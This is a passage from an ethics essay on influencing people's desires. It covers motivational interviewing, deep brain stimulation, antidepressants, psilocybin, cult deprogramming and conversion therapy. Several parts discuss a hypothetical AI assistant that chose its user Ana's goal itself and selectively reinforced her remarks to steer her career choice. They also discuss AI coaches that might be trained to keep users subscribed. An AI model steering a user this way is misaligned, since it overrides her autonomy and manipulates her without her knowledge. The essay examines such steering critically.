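Miller and Rollnick also require that the change be in the client's own interest, not that of another person, service or organisation. They think it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or persuade someone to take part in research.

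These conditions rule out exploitation but not honest mistakes. In *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, Black and Forsberg (2020) imagine an oncologist who sincerely believes another round of chemotherapy would be best for a patient. She has nothing to gain, but she may be wrong. Even if she is right, the patient may have clearly decided against the treatment, and steering him into consent would be paternalistic. The founders ask counsellors both to respect a client's autonomy and to pursue his welfare, but Black and Forsberg argue that when these principles conflict, they can't settle what the counsellor should do.

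### Whether it only strengthens motives already present

Some critics think motivational interviewing manipulates clients while claiming to respect their autonomy. Miller and Rollnick reply that the method can't create motivation to change in someone who has none of his own. In Psychwire's *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller says he sees no conflict with autonomy, because the counsellor draws out the client's own motives.

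Black and Forsberg doubt that the method works only on what a client really values. Reinforcing even a passing remark may influence him, and if the counsellor plays down good reasons on the other side, the client may never weigh them properly. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* finds some support for the founders' view, since even proficient counsellors don't always succeed, as we would expect if the method needs an existing motive. But the paper points out that even if some clients weren't manipulated, others may have been. To find out, we would need to know what each client valued before the sessions began.

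Even if the founders are right about existing motives, their reply permits too much. Black and Forsberg give the example of a bookmaker who encourages a thrill-seeker to place bets that will probably lose. The gambler's desire for a thrill is his own, but that hardly excuses the bookmaker.

The reply is weakest where a decision has no agreed right answer. A woman who is torn about having a child has motives on both sides. One counsellor might draw out how much she enjoys her nieces, and another how much she enjoys her freedom, and each would be strengthening a motive she already had. Suppose that 60 in 100 such women would decide to have a child after seeing the first counsellor, and 40 in 100 after seeing the second. For at least 20 of the 100, the decision would depend on which counsellor they saw.

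Kidney donation raises a further problem because the operation mainly benefits someone else. A man considering giving a kidney to his sister probably loves her, so a counsellor could easily find change talk to reinforce. A counsellor who works for the transplant clinic may also want him to agree. UNC School of Medicine lists kidney donation among the decisions where a counsellor might think it wrong to encourage either choice. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* similarly advises counsellors to draw out and amplify change talk less when the right choice depends on the patient's preferences.

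Tom's counsellor is easier to defend. Tom's drinking is harming him and his daughter, he has agreed to talk about cutting down, and he would probably not mind learning how the counsellor chose her questions. These facts justify her steering much better than the fact that he already had a motive to drink less.

Ana's choice between partnership and teaching is more like the decision about having a child, so by Miller's standards the assistant should have stayed neutral and asked her about both options. The assistant can say that it only strengthened a motive she already had, since she enjoys her Friday afternoons. But she also wants to be a partner, and the assistant could have strengthened that motive instead.

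### How much people change

Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, find modest effects that vary by behaviour and tend to fade. They usually report effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

The evidence on drinking is mixed. *Motivational Interventions for Reducing Excessive Alcohol Consumption Among University Students* found small reductions in daily drinking, but the weekly and monthly reductions were not statistically significant. A few of its studies still found effects after a year or more. *Psychosocial treatment options for adolescents and young adults with alcohol use disorder* pooled two trials and found no significant difference in consumption after six months (effect 0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.20).

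*The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* found that motivational interviewing reduced substance use among people experiencing homelessness by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. This estimate comes from only three studies, two of them of low quality, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The results are clearer for exercise. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* found that people who received motivational interviewing were more active than comparison groups for up to 12 months. The advantage tended to shrink over that time, and there was no good evidence that it lasted beyond the first year.

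If open advice works equally well, a counsellor has less excuse for influence that the client may not notice, so the choice of comparison group matters ethically. Gates and colleagues describe a three-year trial in which a counsellor telephoned dog owners about brushing their dogs' teeth. Owners who received motivational interviewing brushed more often than a control group, but on most measures they did no better than owners who received ordinary advice. The trial had only one counsellor, who may not have followed the method fully.

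These trials measured what people did rather than what they wanted, and Tom could drink less while wanting a pint as much as ever. The method may sometimes change more than behaviour. *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity* (Maagaard and Nielsen, 2025) examines how a client's sense of who he is can shift in his first sessions with an alcohol therapist. But trials that count drinks can't show whether such a shift lasts.

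### Chatbots that use the method

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) had 106 smokers talk with a counsellor built on a large language model. An automated assessment judged 98% of the chatbot's utterances consistent with motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counsellors, though participants found it less empathetic than people typically find human counsellors. Before the conversation and again a week later, the researchers measured how confident participants were that they could quit. That comparison can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of joining a study about quitting.

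Few studies of such systems measure whether people's behaviour changes. *New Doc on the Block*, a review that also covers AI systems not based on language models, counts 5 of its 15 studies as reporting behavioural outcomes. That count is generous, because one of the five measured requests for help with quitting and another measured intentions to quit. The second is still informative, because it found stronger intentions among people who used a chatbot with motivational interviewing than among those who used a neutral one.

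High fidelity to the method is also only partly reassuring. Part of the method is to favour one side of a client's ambivalence, so a chatbot that follows it more closely may steer more consistently. Consistent steering is good for smokers who have asked for help, but not for people who are deciding whether to have a child.

### What an AI coach would lack

An AI coach avoids some of the problems of training people. Gates and colleagues describe a six-month programme for 38 Swedish dairy vets, who use the method to persuade farmers to look after their herds better. After 36 hours of workshops, with feedback on recorded practice, only 29% reached moderate competence, and participants later said it was easy to slip back into giving orders. A chatbot doesn't lapse in this way when its workload is heavy. It is also easier to supervise in one respect, because a developer could do for all its conversations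 what Truax did for Rogers and count how often it reflects each side of people's ambivalence. The count would need to cover months of conversation to catch an assistant like Ana's.

Human counselling is also short. Miller and Rollnick say the method typically takes one or two sessions, and a large trial that extended it to four sessions spread them over 12 weeks. An assistant that talks to Ana most evenings could reflect her remarks selectively hundreds of times. We can't tell from trials of brief counselling how that would affect her, so a coach could reasonably stop after a few sessions unless the user chose to continue.

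A counsellor and her client agree on what change they are discussing before she draws out reasons for it. Ana's assistant skipped this stage and picked the goal itself. Even an agreed goal can be the wrong one. *Target behaviour?* (Smith and Kyriacou, 2025) criticises the method's use in British social work because the method assumes clients have an autonomy that poverty and inequality may deny them. If Ana's firm is unfair to mothers, a coach that helps her explore her reasons for wanting less may be treating the firm's fault as a problem with her motivation.

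When counselling goes badly, the client can usually complain to the counsellor's employer, and often to a professional body that can discipline the counsellor. It is harder to hold a particular person responsible for what an AI coach does, because nobody at the company decides which of Ana's remarks to reflect back to her. The difference is smaller than it may seem because, as Forsberg and colleagues note, nobody needs permission or a certificate to practise motivational interviewing. But a badly designed AI coach could mislead millions of users in the same way, far more people than an unqualified counsellor has time to see.

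The founders' rule against using the method to sell things is the hardest to apply to an AI coach. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025) warns that malicious actors could use language models to apply the method for unethical purposes. But a coach's own developer could break the rule without malice, because the product it sells is further conversation. A counsellor paid by the session also has some interest in keeping her clients, but a company that charges a subscription could train its coach on whatever keeps people subscribed. If Ana wondered aloud whether she was spending too many evenings with the assistant, a coach trained this way might ask what she gets out of their talks, and she would easily think of reasons to stay.

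## Brain stimulation and psychiatric treatment

Deep brain stimulation sends an electric current into the brain, which can change a patient's mood or tastes without giving him anything to think about. It can therefore bypass his assessment of reasons completely, whereas a counsellor can influence a client only through conversation. But the patients have agreed to an operation, and most want relief from a movement disorder, not a change in what they care about.

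In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. Nobody is sure how the treatment works (Meier and D'Sa, 2025, *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*). One hypothesis is that the current inhibits nearby neurons much as a lesion would, but only while the current is on. Doctors can adjust its strength, frequency and pulse width, or switch it off.

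*Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) lists deep brain stimulation as an accepted treatment for essential tremor, Parkinson's disease and primary dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions. The only psychiatric condition on the list is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that has resisted other treatment. The paper classes stimulation for depression, addiction, anorexia and other psychiatric conditions as experimental.

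Most of the effects on mood and thought depend on the current, so doctors can compare the same patient with the stimulator on and off. The comparison is imperfect because some effects take a few hours to wear off, the electrodes leave scars, and long-term stimulation may slowly alter the brain.

### A choice made with the stimulator off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received a stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his motor symptoms became so bad that he was bedridden. They found no workable setting in between. He could live in a nursing home with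 a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily life reasonably well.

His doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to decide then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward. A Ulysses contract normally lets doctors restore the signer's competence, but this man authorised a treatment that would make him incompetent.

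His choice has an authority that Ana's later approval lacks. He had already been manic, but the current wasn't influencing him when he decided, so the circularity objection doesn't apply. Still, he consented to less than it may seem. He was bedridden when his doctors asked him, and he presumably wanted to move. Accepting the mania so that he could move doesn't mean that he endorsed what he wanted while manic.

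### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a stranger and less harmful change. Mr. B. was 59 and had suffered from OCD for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months, with the help of cognitive behavioural therapy, his score on a standard scale of OCD symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

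About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades his favourites had been the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else without tiring. But whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

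Mantione and colleagues think this suggests that the stimulation directly changed his taste. The timing makes coincidence unlikely, but the effect may have been indirect. They also suggest that Cash's songs suited his new confidence, since he felt like the hero of a film when he listened to them. If he lost that confidence when the current stopped, the Stones may have suited his mood better. A blind test, in which someone switched off the current without telling him and then played him both Cash and the Stones, would at least rule out the effect of his expectations.

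Mr. B.'s case suggests that a device can change what a person enjoys for its own sake, and that the old taste can survive the change. This wasn't reshaping, because nobody set out to change his taste in music.

### How often patients change

Cases like these show what can happen but not how often. According to *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, Frederic Gilbert and a colleague found that most publications about loss of control and unwanted personality change after stimulation weren't based on empirical data. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, which responds to a review by Gilbert and colleagues, adds that Parkinson's disease itself often causes depression, anxiety and apathy, so changes seen after surgery may come from the disease rather than the stimulation.

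In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The most common answers were characteristics such as humour, optimism and confidence. The patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and 6 and 12 months afterwards. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 4 reported a marked loss at six months and 23 a marked gain. The care partners' ratings were similar.

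These results are reassuring, but the researchers could detect only losses that patients had worried about beforehand. A man who had worried only about losing his sense of humour might have become reckless with money, and the researchers would have missed it. The study also had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't have surgery.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. They asked 17 people with stimulators, and a close relative of each, to look back on how the patient's personality had changed over a median of four years of treatment. Twelve patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. But the scoring counted a trait as changed if the answers leaned even slightly one way, and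 the disease will have progressed over those years. Among 15 patients who had a drug pump instead of electrodes, 11 relatives also reported more neuroticism, so the electrodes probably don't fully explain the change.

Patients and relatives also disagreed about how the patients had changed. Eight of the 17 patients with stimulators thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* describes a study of 40 patients in which relatives reported after three months that the patients were acting with less forethought. It seems likely that most patients keep the characteristics they value and a minority lose something, but patients aren't always the best judges of how they have changed.

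Patients' goals for the treatment change more often. Kubu, Frazier and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' shifting goals for deep brain stimulation and informed consent*, had 52 patients with Parkinson's disease rank their goals before and after surgery. At three months, 81% had reordered the symptoms they wanted treated, and 77% had reordered their behavioural goals, the things they hoped to be able to do. Symptoms tended to fall in the ranking as they improved, which is unsurprising, since someone whose tremor has gone will worry more about something else.

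The changes in behavioural goals had no such connection with improvement, and Kubu and colleagues suggest that stimulation therefore doesn't affect goals closer to a person's core values. The lack of a connection doesn't establish this, because most patients reordered these goals, and the current could have caused that even if improvement didn't. Chance could also explain it, since people may reorder a list of goals after three months even without an operation.

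### Feeling like oneself

Patients with OCD often describe the change from deep brain stimulation as a return to themselves. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 patients, some of whom felt different as soon as the current came on. One said, "I am back again: I can feel myself again." Another felt as if they had suddenly fallen in love, and a third became happier but also more indifferent. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) interviewed 18 patients for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* and found more trust and self-confidence, but also a less reflective and more careless attitude to things in general. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have instead reported feeling alienated from themselves after surgery.

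These feelings aren't enough to show that a change was good, because someone who suddenly feels cheerful and confident may well feel that this is who she really is, whether or not it is. Meier and D'Sa point out that people often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two blend into one coherent story. A patient's sense of being herself again is better evidence if she also prefers that state when the stimulation is off, or if people who knew her before the illness say she is like she was then.

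### Antidepressants and psilocybin

Far more people take antidepressants than have electrodes implanted, and researchers can test drugs against a placebo. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). They wanted to know whether the drug changes personality or patients merely describe themselves more favourably once they are less depressed.

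Patients who recovered on the placebo did not report similar changes, as they should have if patients were only describing themselves more favourably. Depression in the placebo group improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and extraversion hardly changed. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. The first ratio is so high partly because neuroticism changed so little in the placebo patients.

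Cognitive therapy also changed personality more than the placebo did, but the difference in neuroticism was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for improvement in depression. Among patients who responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism fell more were less likely to relapse, which suggests that the personality change may be part of how the drug works. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* also raises the possibility that the drug acts on a third factor that underlies both personality and depression.

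It isn't always clear whether a change in traits has also changed a patient's desires. A woman who avoided promotion because she dreaded criticism might apply for it after three months on paroxetine. She may have wanted promotion all along, in which case the drug only reduced the fear that held her back. If she had never wanted it, the drug has changed her desires, though neither she nor her doctor intended that.

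Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, raises the same issue more dramatically. A patient can stop taking an antidepressant, but she can't withdraw from a psilocybin session that ended months ago. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v escitalopram treatment* describes a randomised, double-blind trial in which Weiss and colleagues compared psilocybin therapy with an antidepressant in people with moderate to severe depression. They measured personality at the start, after six weeks and after six months. They also examined whether a patient's expectations, or her experiences during the sessions, affected how much she changed, since someone who hopes a psychedelic will change her may report that it has.

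### Warning patients that they may change

Under enhanced consent, doctors would tell patients the usual medical risks and also warn them that they may change as people. Meier and D'Sa think doctors may need to mention the effects of stimulation on decision-making before implanting the device, and again whenever the patient consents to a later procedure, because the current could be influencing that decision.

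A vague warning could do harm. Merner and colleagues worry that public concern about unwanted personality change may affect patients' decisions about surgery and add to stigma. A doctor could describe the results for the 49 patients in their study instead of saying "your personality may change". She could add that relatives sometimes notice impulsiveness before patients do, and that the patient's goals will probably shift within months.

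A warning can help a patient plan, even though Paul would object that it cannot tell her what being changed will be like. She could write down which changes she would accept, name a relative who may raise concerns, and agree on a date to review the settings. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert insist that, in research, the motivation must be the patient's own, so the relative should not be the one who wants the operation. They also note that psychiatric patients referred for neurosurgery can have unrealistically high hopes, which a doctor may have to correct before the patient can take in a warning.

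Accepting a treatment's risks is also different from authorising every change it causes. Mr. B. agreed to brain stimulation for OCD, and it made him fond of Johnny Cash. If it had made him indifferent to his wife instead, his doctors would still have had to offer to adjust the stimulation, even though he had consented to the treatment.

### Which state speaks for the patient

The Dutch patient was competent in only one state, which made it easy to decide when to ask him. Meier and D'Sa invent a harder case. Ruth's stimulator controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She then develops bowel cancer, and can have either a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place or a difficult one that might remove it. She is competent whether the stimulator is on or off, but with it on she thinks the difficult operation isn't worth the risk, and with it off she feels able to face it.

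Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed:

| Rule | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | Simple operation, if the stimulator is usually on | Her settings may change later |
| Follow her latest choice | Difficult operation | She may have spent little time in that state |
| Follow her earliest choice | Simple operation | She had the least time to reflect, and the law gives priority to her latest choice |
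| Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other | She decides again | She has no neutral state in which to compare them |
| Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states | Depends on what surgeons can do | There may be no such treatment, or no real choice left |

They don't recommend one rule for every case, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic. Showing Ruth her own reasons seems best when there is time. It might not produce agreement, but she would at least learn that her pessimism comes and goes with the current and could take that into account.

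Following the preferences she has in her usual state is reasonable for a decision about cancer, since she will probably live with the result in that state. But it would be a bad rule for deciding whether to keep the stimulator on, because whichever setting doctors had chosen first would become her usual state, and her preferences in that state would then count in favour of keeping it.

### Whether illness makes the difference

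Many people would say that doctors are only making these patients well. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change of personality is often an undesirable side effect in a movement disorder but may be part of recovery in OCD. In OCD, the treatment suppresses unwanted thoughts and so leaves the patient freer to act on her own desires.

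Illness can help justify treatment even when there is no earlier, healthy self to restore. Mr. B. had been ill since he was about thirteen, so he had never been a healthy adult. A better justification for treating him is that he wanted to be rid of his symptoms while he still had them, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. This justification is weaker for a patient with anorexia who values being thin and regards treatment as an attack on who she is. It also covers only the symptoms, so Mr. B.'s illness gave nobody a reason to change his taste in music.

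Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert think the ethical question is whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. They point out that divorce and bereavement also force people to revise their sense of who they are. But a patient's experience can't be the only test while the change is still affecting his judgement. A man in a manic state, for example, may find it liberating to spend money he doesn't have.

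### What reversibility adds

A brain stimulator can be switched off, which gives the patient a chance to judge the change it caused without being under its influence. The Dutch patient's doctors could have switched his off every year and asked whether he still preferred the ward to the nursing home. This is harder with most other treatments. Surgery that destroys brain tissue is usually permanent, and some psychiatric drugs take weeks to leave the body.

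But the illness comes back when the device is switched off, so a patient who dislikes what stimulation has done to her character may have to choose between her former character and her ability to walk. She also depends on her doctor to adjust the device, whereas she could stop taking a pill by herself. Some consequences remain whatever the setting. The Dutch patient still had his debts when his judgement returned, and Meier and D'Sa note that memories of one state carry over into the other, so nobody goes back to being exactly who she was.

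If Ana stopped using her assistant, her interest in teaching would not disappear overnight the way Mr. B.'s interest in Johnny Cash did when his stimulation stopped. Nobody could temporarily restore her earlier preferences to ask what she thought of the change. The assistant therefore has more reason than a doctor with an adjustable device to ask before it changes anything.

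## Deprogramming and conversion therapy

In the 1970s some American parents began paying strangers, known as deprogrammers, to change adult children who had joined new religious movements such as the Unification Church, led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Patients with brain stimulators have usually asked for help, but these converts had asked to be left alone. Deprogrammers held a convert in a house or motel room and argued with him for days to get him to renounce the group. Carol Giambalvo, who worked in the 1980s for the Cult Awareness Network, an American anti-cult organisation, later said that deprogrammers detained people in their own homes or in a cabin more often than they abducted them. She described beatings, handcuffs and even rape in a minority of cases, but also thought that deprogramming had helped to free many people.

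### The stolen self

Parents who respected religious freedom had no obvious ground for objecting to a child's new faith. According to *Joining a 'cult'*, they argued that the groups weren't genuine religions and that the converts hadn't really chosen to join, because recruiters had brainwashed them. The parents could then say they were rescuing their children rather than overruling them. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* reports that deprogrammers saw their task as restoring relationships the convert had valued before joining.

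Some critics of cults made the more careful claim that deprogramming restored a person's ability to choose, and *Legal Considerations* notes that she might then choose to go back to the group. A deprogrammer who believed this would have had to let her go back if she still wanted to after thinking it over. A deprogrammer who kept her in the room until she renounced the group was trying to get a particular answer.

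The law professor Richard Delgado gave the best-known legal defence of intervention. In *Religious Totalism as Slavery* (1980–81), he argues that a free decision needs both knowledge and the capacity to use it, and that cults never let a recruit have both at once. At the first meeting her mind is clear, but recruiters hide who they are. Weeks later she knows more about the group, but isolation, lack of sleep, poor food and guilt have left her unable to decide freely.

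Delgado then proposes treating extreme cases as slavery, which the US Constitution forbids even if the slave agreed to it. A court would not need to decide whether a member had joined voluntarily, and could disregard any praise she gave her way of life. This is a good reason to free people from a group that keeps them in servitude. But freeing a slave doesn't require changing his beliefs, so the argument can't justify holding a member until she changes her mind. Delgado notes that opponents could use the comparison with slavery against forcible deprogramming.

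*When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (Delgado, 1984) defends deprogramming for people who can't understand or overcome the coercion and deceit that led them to join a religious group. Delgado replies to several critics but mainly to Shapiro, who objected on behalf of religious freedom. Such critics wanted a strict test for intervention. A 1978 comment in a Harvard civil-liberties journal, which Delgado quotes, would allow it only if specific techniques of involuntary coercion had demonstrably deprived a person of her own mind. Being tired, devoted and misinformed would not be enough, since the same is true of many monks and soldiers.

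The disagreement was partly scientific. Delgado relied on psychiatrists and social scientists who thought they could tell which groups brainwashed people. Dick Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, replied that these experts were a small minority of the scholars who had studied the question. Most sociologists were also highly critical of deprogramming. But Delgado's point about timing doesn't depend on brainwashing. If recruiters hide the name of their church until a visitor has made friends there, they have misled her, even if she is thinking clearly.

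### Five young adults in San Francisco

Courts had to rule on this dispute when parents asked for legal custody of their adult children. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the parents of five Unification Church members, all over 21, asked a California judge to make them temporary conservators, a kind of guardian, saying their children were victims of mind control. The law allowed conservatorship for people likely to be deceived by "artful or designing persons".

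The experts disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the five. One of the parents' witnesses thought the church practised coercive persuasion, but admitted that her findings didn't fit any category in the standard diagnostic manual. A psychiatrist for the members said it was a speculative theory that coercive persuasion could happen without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear. He thought the members' experiences were typical of religious devotion. The five said that nobody had restrained them, and one had left the group and come back after four days' reflection. But their evidence suggested that recruiters used another organisation's name and didn't mention Moon or his church at first, as Delgado said cults generally do.

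The judge sided with the parents, saying that he could see a parent's love for a child and "I don't even have to go beyond that." The appeal court overturned his orders, holding that the wording about artful persons was too vague to justify taking away an adult's liberty. It held that the state could force treatment only on people too disabled to look after themselves, under the safeguards of mental-health law. Anything less, it said, would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". The court also doubted that a judge could decide whether faith or coercion had changed someone's life without passing judgement on the faith.

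While the appeal was pending, the court ordered the parents not to use anyone to alter their children's beliefs. By the time of the decision, three of the five had nevertheless renounced the church, accepted the conservatorships and withdrawn from the case. When the first did so, her lawyers said they couldn't tell whether she had acted freely. Of the other two, one asked the court not to pursue her parents for contempt and the other asked it to go ahead. The court dropped the matter, partly because the parents had acted out of devotion.

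### Jason Scott

Jason Scott was 18 and belonged to a Pentecostal church that his mother distrusted. A volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network put her in touch with the deprogrammer Rick Ross. According to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*, three men handcuffed Scott, taped his mouth and drove him for more than two hours to a rented beach house. Ross then spent days trying to convince him that his church was a destructive cult, until Scott escaped.

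A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but Scott also sued. In 1995 a federal jury awarded him nearly $5 million, including $1,087,500 from the network, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999). The network went bankrupt. An appeal court upheld the award in *Scott v. Ross* in 1998, although there was a dissent in the Ninth Circuit on the ground that the network had neither known about the referral nor controlled what followed. Other targets of deprogramming had sued before Scott, and LeMoult described their lawsuits in the *Fordham Law Review* as a counterattack.

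Many others were grateful. In 1977 Christianity Today's *deprogramming cults fight back* reported that many people came out of deprogramming strongly opposed to a group they had once been willing to die for, and tried to get others to leave. David Molko, who had left the Unification Church, sued it for deceiving and brainwashing him. California's highest court ruled in 1988 that he could take his claim to a jury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of ‘Moonie’ Court Ruling on Mainline Religions*. He later became a deprogrammer.

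Three of five recanted in *Katz*, but five people are too few to give a success rate, and those who speak to reporters or go to court aren't representative of the rest. Even a better count wouldn't settle whether deprogramming was justified, because of the circularity objection. If deprogramming turned 60 in every 100 people against their group, about 60 would probably say it had helped them, whether recruiters had brainwashed all of them or none. Each side can also explain away the other's witnesses. Delgado notes that members may praise a group because it has indoctrinated them, and that the group can dismiss those who leave as brainwashed by the deprogrammer.

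### What conversion therapy does

Conversion therapy is any attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, usually so that a gay person becomes heterosexual or a transgender person stops being transgender. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), therapists used to make patients vomit, give them severe electric shocks, or tell them to snap an elastic band on their wrists when they had an unwanted thought, but most now use only talk therapy.

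In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research on attempts to change people's sexual orientation. It found few rigorous studies, and concluded that such attempts were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. In 2021 the association passed a resolution opposing them. Some clients say they have changed, but a man who says this may mean that he has stopped having sex with men, or that he now calls himself straight. Neither shows that he has stopped being attracted to men.

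The newer evidence on harm comes mostly from surveys. Researchers ask adults whether anyone ever tried to change them, then compare the mental health of those who say yes with that of similar adults who say no. Colorado told the Supreme Court that the therapy is associated with depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. This association doesn't show that the therapy caused the harm, because parents may be more likely to send a child who is already in distress. Suppose that 30 in 100 people who went through the therapy have attempted suicide, compared with 15 in 100 people who never had it. If 20 of those 30 first attempted suicide before the therapy began, the therapy can't have caused those first attempts.

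Surveys can also miss people at both extremes. People who killed themselves can't answer, and those who now consider themselves straight may not join a survey of gay people. Researchers could settle the matter only by randomly assigning teenagers to the therapy, which no ethics committee should allow. Still, a doctor doesn't need proof of harm to reject a treatment that has no good evidence of benefit and plausibly makes some patients worse.

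### Fraud and bans

One legal response is to sue for false promises. In 2015 a New Jersey jury found that JONAH, a Jewish organisation that offered to help clients overcome same-sex attraction, had broken the state's consumer-fraud law. Such a claim doesn't require a court to say which desires people should have. But it doesn't protect people from a therapist who admits that the therapy probably won't work, or from a relative who charges nothing.

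Some countries have banned conversion therapy, but they differ over adults who consent to it. Since 2022, Canada has made it a crime to put anyone through it, even a consenting adult. Germany's 2020 law covers minors, and adults only if their consent was flawed, for instance because someone threatened or deceived them. In the United States, 27 states had full or partial bans by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026).

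Colorado's law, passed in 2019, applies to licensed professionals who treat minors. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor there, challenged it. She says she uses only conversation and sets no goals of her own, and that some of her young clients come to her hoping to reduce unwanted attractions. Two lower courts refused to suspend the law for her, reasoning that it regulated treatment and restricted speech only incidentally.

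On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one on free speech grounds. Colorado's law let Chiles tell a gay teenager that she would help him accept himself, but not that she would help him change. The majority called this viewpoint discrimination, which the Constitution almost never permits, and sent the case back to the lower courts for much stricter review. The ruling concerns the law only as it applies to talk therapy, since Chiles did not object to the ban on physical methods. The majority did not find that the therapy works or is safe.

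Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority, but added that a law restricting what counsellors say without favouring one side would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the state was regulating a harmful medical treatment, even though it consists of words. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* similarly warns that the decision weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy.

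In July 2026 a federal appeal court cited the decision when it revived a challenge to local bans in Missouri, Gryboski (2026) reports in *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*. Colorado's governor has responded to the decision by signing a new bill on counselling, according to a hostile report by Unruh (2026), *Colorado officials decide their best path going forward is to wiggle around*.

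### Five explanations of the wrong

Most people who know this history think that deprogramming and conversion therapy are wrong, but they could give at least five different reasons.

The obvious objection to what Ross did is that he used force. It was wrong to hold Scott in a beach house even if his church was as destructive as Ross believed. If a group locked a member in, the police could rightly break down the door, because they would be giving her back the choice to leave, but the deprogrammers were the ones confining Scott. Force also can't explain what is wrong with conversion therapy for an adult who books his own appointments. It is more relevant to the case of a teenager, who may agree to the therapy because he depends on parents who want him to have it.

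A therapist whose methods fail has wasted the client's time and money, and has cheated him if she promised success. Many clients would also blame themselves for not changing. But failure can't be the main objection to deprogramming, which worked best on the people who recanted. Nobody thinks that Ross would have treated Scott better by succeeding. If a change is wrong for some other reason, failure may even limit the damage, because the person keeps the desires or beliefs that someone tried to take from him.

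Harm better explains why conversion therapy is wrong, and it is reason enough to keep the therapy away from children. But whether the therapy is wrong then depends on how the evidence turns out. If a new study found that a gentler version left clients no more depressed than before, many gay people would still object to it. Adults also accept risks to get things they want, as patients do when they agree to brain surgery, so harm alone doesn't show that a willing adult shouldn't be allowed to take the risk.

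Others would say that conversion therapists apply a false standard of what is good for people, one that has long served to oppress gay people. There is nothing wrong with being gay, so it needs no cure. The Supreme Court's majority pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. It argued that Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state at that time to forbid counsellors to reassure gay clients. This history shows that experts can be confident and wrong about which desires are sick. It doesn't show that one standard is as good as another, because professional opinion has changed for good reasons.

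Much of what is wrong with conversion therapy comes from its false standard, but this is less true of deprogramming. Some of the groups did deceive and exhaust recruits, and parents who wanted their children to see this may have been right. Deprogramming was wrong even when the parents were right about the group.

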